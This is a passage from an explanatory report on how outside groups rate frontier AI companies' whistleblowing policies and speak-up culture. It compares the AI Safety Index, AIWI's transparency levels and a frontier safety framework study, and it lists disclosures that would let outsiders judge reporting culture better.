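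Sources closer to the subject have other limits. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government on safety worries among staff at leading AI companies. Its co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate", which is an impression rather than a rate. The survey by the AI vendor Writer asked about fear of reporting, and HRreview adds that 28% of respondents had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased outputs. But these respondents use AI at work, and most could report a bad output without threatening a product launch.

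No frontier developer appears to have published a staff survey that separates people who had a safety concern from people who didn't and counts how many of those with a concern did not raise it. Several developers could produce one together by having one outside organisation ask their staff the same ten questions and publish the combined results with the response rates. Combining results would also make small safety teams easier to study. Six companies with eight-person safety teams would have a group of 48, large enough to report on without identifying anyone.

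## How outside groups rate companies' reporting culture

Without a published staff survey, job applicants, investors and regulators have to judge a company's reporting culture from outside. They can read the company's policy if it is public, ask the company questions, and search court records and the press for people who say they suffered for speaking up. They can also talk to former employees, who are often freer to answer but may be unusually unhappy with the company. Published ratings rely mainly on companies' policies and their statements about those policies.

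At least three ratings cover AI developers. The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies in its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its "Publish Your Policies" campaign, grades only how much each company makes public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk, and one of its criteria is "a strong speak-up culture".

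| | Public policy, June 2026 | AI Safety Index: policy quality (out of 10) | Publication campaign: level (0 to 2) | Framework study: speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 5.7 | 0 | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 1 | 25% |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 0 | 0% |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 75% |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | 0 | Not rated |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | Not rated | Not rated |
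| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | 75% |

xAI does very badly in the index and well in the framework study, while Google DeepMind does the reverse. Most of the disagreement comes from which documents the raters read.

### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition appeared in July 2026 and uses evidence up to June 3, so it predates OpenAI's October dismissals. In April, the institute sent nine companies a survey with 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. It asked whether a whistleblowing policy exists and is public, what people may report and to whom, whom the policy protects, and whether it covers honest mistakes. It also asked about anonymity, deadlines, access to AI expertise, going to regulators or journalists, and whether investigators need management's approval. The remaining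 whistleblowing questions were about forbidden kinds of retaliation, the consequences for people who retaliate, and contract terms that could keep staff quiet. The institute did not ask how many people had used the channel or what had happened to them.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answered these questions in 2026. Google DeepMind said nothing had changed since the previous survey, so its 2025 answers still stood. Z.ai said the same, but it had declined to answer in 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the survey, and the institute scored xAI on its 2025 answers.

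The institute then gave each company 0 to 10 points on 29 items, using the survey and anything public, with 0 where it found no information. The four leading companies scored as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Running and checking the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
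| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The most important result is that all nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their system works, for independent certification, and for watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation. These items come closest to showing whether people can report safely. Meta's score of 2 comes entirely from training, which can have its own problems. A former insider at an unnamed AI company told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken part in whistleblowing training.

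Several of the higher scores depend on answers that nobody outside the company can check. Every company that answered the question about independence, including xAI in 2025, chose the strongest of three options: its investigators can look into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Because these answers were identical, they can't be used to tell good systems from bad ones. Meta got full marks for protecting people who report breaches of its safety framework because it ticked the matching box, although it also wrote that its protocols for such reports were still under development.

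Some scores are hard to reconcile with the evidence. In the 2025 survey published by the Future of Life Institute, Google appears to have claimed the strictest deadlines on offer, including an outcome within 90 days. Yet in the 2026 index it scored 0 for acknowledging reports within a week and 2 for giving feedback within three months. The scorers may have discounted a promise because it was unpublished, but they gave Google full marks for other unpublished promises. OpenAI scored 0 for anonymous reporting with two-way messages, although its policy lets investigators ask anonymous reporters questions through the hotline. The item scores are useful for deciding what to ask a company, but a gap of 0.1 between Anthropic and Google is not meaningful.

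The index also covers each company's record. The institute collects information on public disputes, resignations, leaks and contract terms, and an expert panel weighs it together with the company's policies and legal structure. The panel gives one grade for all of this, so reporting culture has no separate grade. Anthropic got a B and Google DeepMind a C-, although their policy scores were nearly identical. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. Alibaba, for example, dismissed an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault.

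A record of public disputes has the same weakness as a count of hotline reports. The index found no known cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid, or that few journalists were looking. Google has far more employees than Mistral and will have more lawsuits even if it treats people equally well. The index also lists a lawsuit that failed, in which a judge dismissed all the claims of a Google sales employee in Britain who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager.

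As an example of good practice, the institute describes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The index cites no such survey from any of the nine companies. A company could reach 70% even if many people with a concern stayed silent.

### AIWI's levels of transparency

AIWI's campaign avoids most of these difficulties by rating what companies disclose rather than judging quality. At level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a contact address. At level 1, it publishes the policy in enough detail for an outsider to evaluate it, including who may report what, how investigations work and how long they take. At level 2, it also publishes results, such as the number of reports, whether reporters were satisfied and what share of them have since left. The campaign's table puts OpenAI at level 1, five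 other companies at level 0 and none at level 2.

AIWI's table still puts Anthropic at level 0, although the company published a policy in December 2025 and has since updated it. AIWI may not have revised the table, or it may consider the policy too narrow, because the policy covers only breaches of Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic confirmed in its 2026 survey answers that its broader policy is still internal. The Future of Life Institute counted only OpenAI as having a public policy in its winter 2025 edition, but now counts Anthropic too.

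OpenAI's level 1 rating is also debatable. AIWI's description of that level includes an appeal process and a clear statement that the policy creates enforceable rights, and AIWI found neither in OpenAI's 2026 policy. AIWI presents the items at each level as examples, so OpenAI doesn't necessarily need all of them, but a strict reader could put every company at level 0.

A level is easy to check and hard to inflate, but AIWI warns that a company can reach level 1 with a poor policy, and level 2 even if the figures it publishes show retaliation. Outsiders would still learn much more from a company at level 2, and publishing such figures is not unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases. It also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three. Google's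 5.6 is therefore a good score for an AI company but may be a poor one by other industries' standards.

### The sentence behind Microsoft's 75%

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria using only the companies' safety frameworks. For speak-up culture, they gave 90% to both Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. Microsoft and xAI got 75%, and six companies got 0%.

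Microsoft's 75% score is based on one quoted passage from its framework, under which employees can raise concerns about the framework through "existing concern reporting channels, with protection from retaliation and the option for anonymity". The score is generous for such a short passage, because 75% on the study's scale means that a company addresses the criterion well and in substantial detail.

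The passage is decent evidence that Microsoft has a channel, since thousands of employees could contradict it if it were false. Microsoft also promises in it not to retaliate. But the passage can't show whether anyone has used the channel to report a concern about AI, whether that person still works on the same projects a year later, or whether the report changed a launch. Boeing could have written almost the same thing in 2023, when its employees distrusted the anonymity of its online reporting portal.

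The criterion's name makes the score easy to misread. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the source of the study's criteria, describes a speak-up culture as a workplace where employees feel comfortable raising concerns without fear. Reporting processes are one feature of such a workplace, and a framework can show that they exist, but only employees can say whether they feel comfortable using them. A more accurate name for the criterion would be "promises a protected reporting channel".

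Reading only the framework can also make a company look worse than it is. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't commit to non-retaliation, although the policy itself, a separate document, forbids retaliation. Reading only xAI's framework makes the company look better than it is. The framework promises to protect whistleblowers, but in the 2025 survey xAI apparently said that its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations and set no deadlines.

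None of this matters much for the study's overall ranking. Speak-up culture is a third of the culture score, which is 10% of the governance score, which is 25% of the total. It therefore counts for about 0.8% of the total, and Microsoft's 75% adds roughly 0.6 percentage points to its overall score of 18%. It becomes a problem when someone quotes the 75% alone as a measure of Microsoft's culture.

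There may be better evidence about Microsoft elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute names it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, among large companies that are open about their reporting systems, including by publishing yearly statistics. But company-wide totals would help here only if they included a separate figure for AI.

### What a missing policy tells an outsider

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more than they publish, or less than they promise. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the documentation it had committed to share in its framework. Stelling and colleagues defend relying on frameworks because these are formal commitments that outsiders can compare across companies, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. They also chose practices they think companies should document publicly, so they treat an omission as a weakness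 in itself. AIWI adds that a private policy can hide restrictive terms, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until 2024.

This is a reasonable defence, but how much a missing policy reveals depends on how common it is to publish one. Suppose half of all AI companies have a good reporting system, and those companies are twice as likely to publish their policy as the rest. If 30% of the good ones and 15% of the bad ones publish, which is close to the current rate of two in nine, the chance that a company without a public policy has a good system is

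0.70 / (0.70 + 0.85) ≈ 45%

That is barely below the 50% we started with. If 90% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones published, the chance would be

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55) ≈ 15%

So a missing policy is weak evidence against a company today, but would become much stronger if most companies published.

Companies have said little about why they keep their whistleblowing policies private, even though the survey asks them directly. Meta replied that its policy is available to all its personnel and summarised in its public code of conduct, but didn't say why the full policy is private. xAI gave no explanation in 2025. Google pointed to its public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected to share more soon, and has since done so.

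The best argument for keeping reporting policies private is probably legal risk. A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, and SB 53 already penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may create liability, but regard that liability as the accountability these documents are supposed to provide. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker argument because, as AIWI points out, a reporting policy doesn't contain any.

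### Disclosures that would let an outsider judge more

Each of these would answer a question that current ratings can't, at some cost to the company:

- The whole policy, together with any internal policies it refers to. Lawyers would have to review them, and employees could hold the company to every deadline.
- The standard employment, equity and exit agreements. Rivals would see the terms, and the company would find it harder to offer a departing critic something stricter.
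- The number of AI safety concerns over three years, how many got an answer before the launch in question, and how many changed a decision. Small numbers could help colleagues identify a reporter, and the press may treat an increase as bad news.
- What happened to people who reported under their own names over the following year, as an outside reviewer found it. The reviewer costs money, and a dismissed employee's lawyer could use a bad result in court.
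- The share of staff with a safety concern who kept it to themselves, with the wording of the question and the response rate. The first result may be embarrassing, and dropping the question the next year would look worse.
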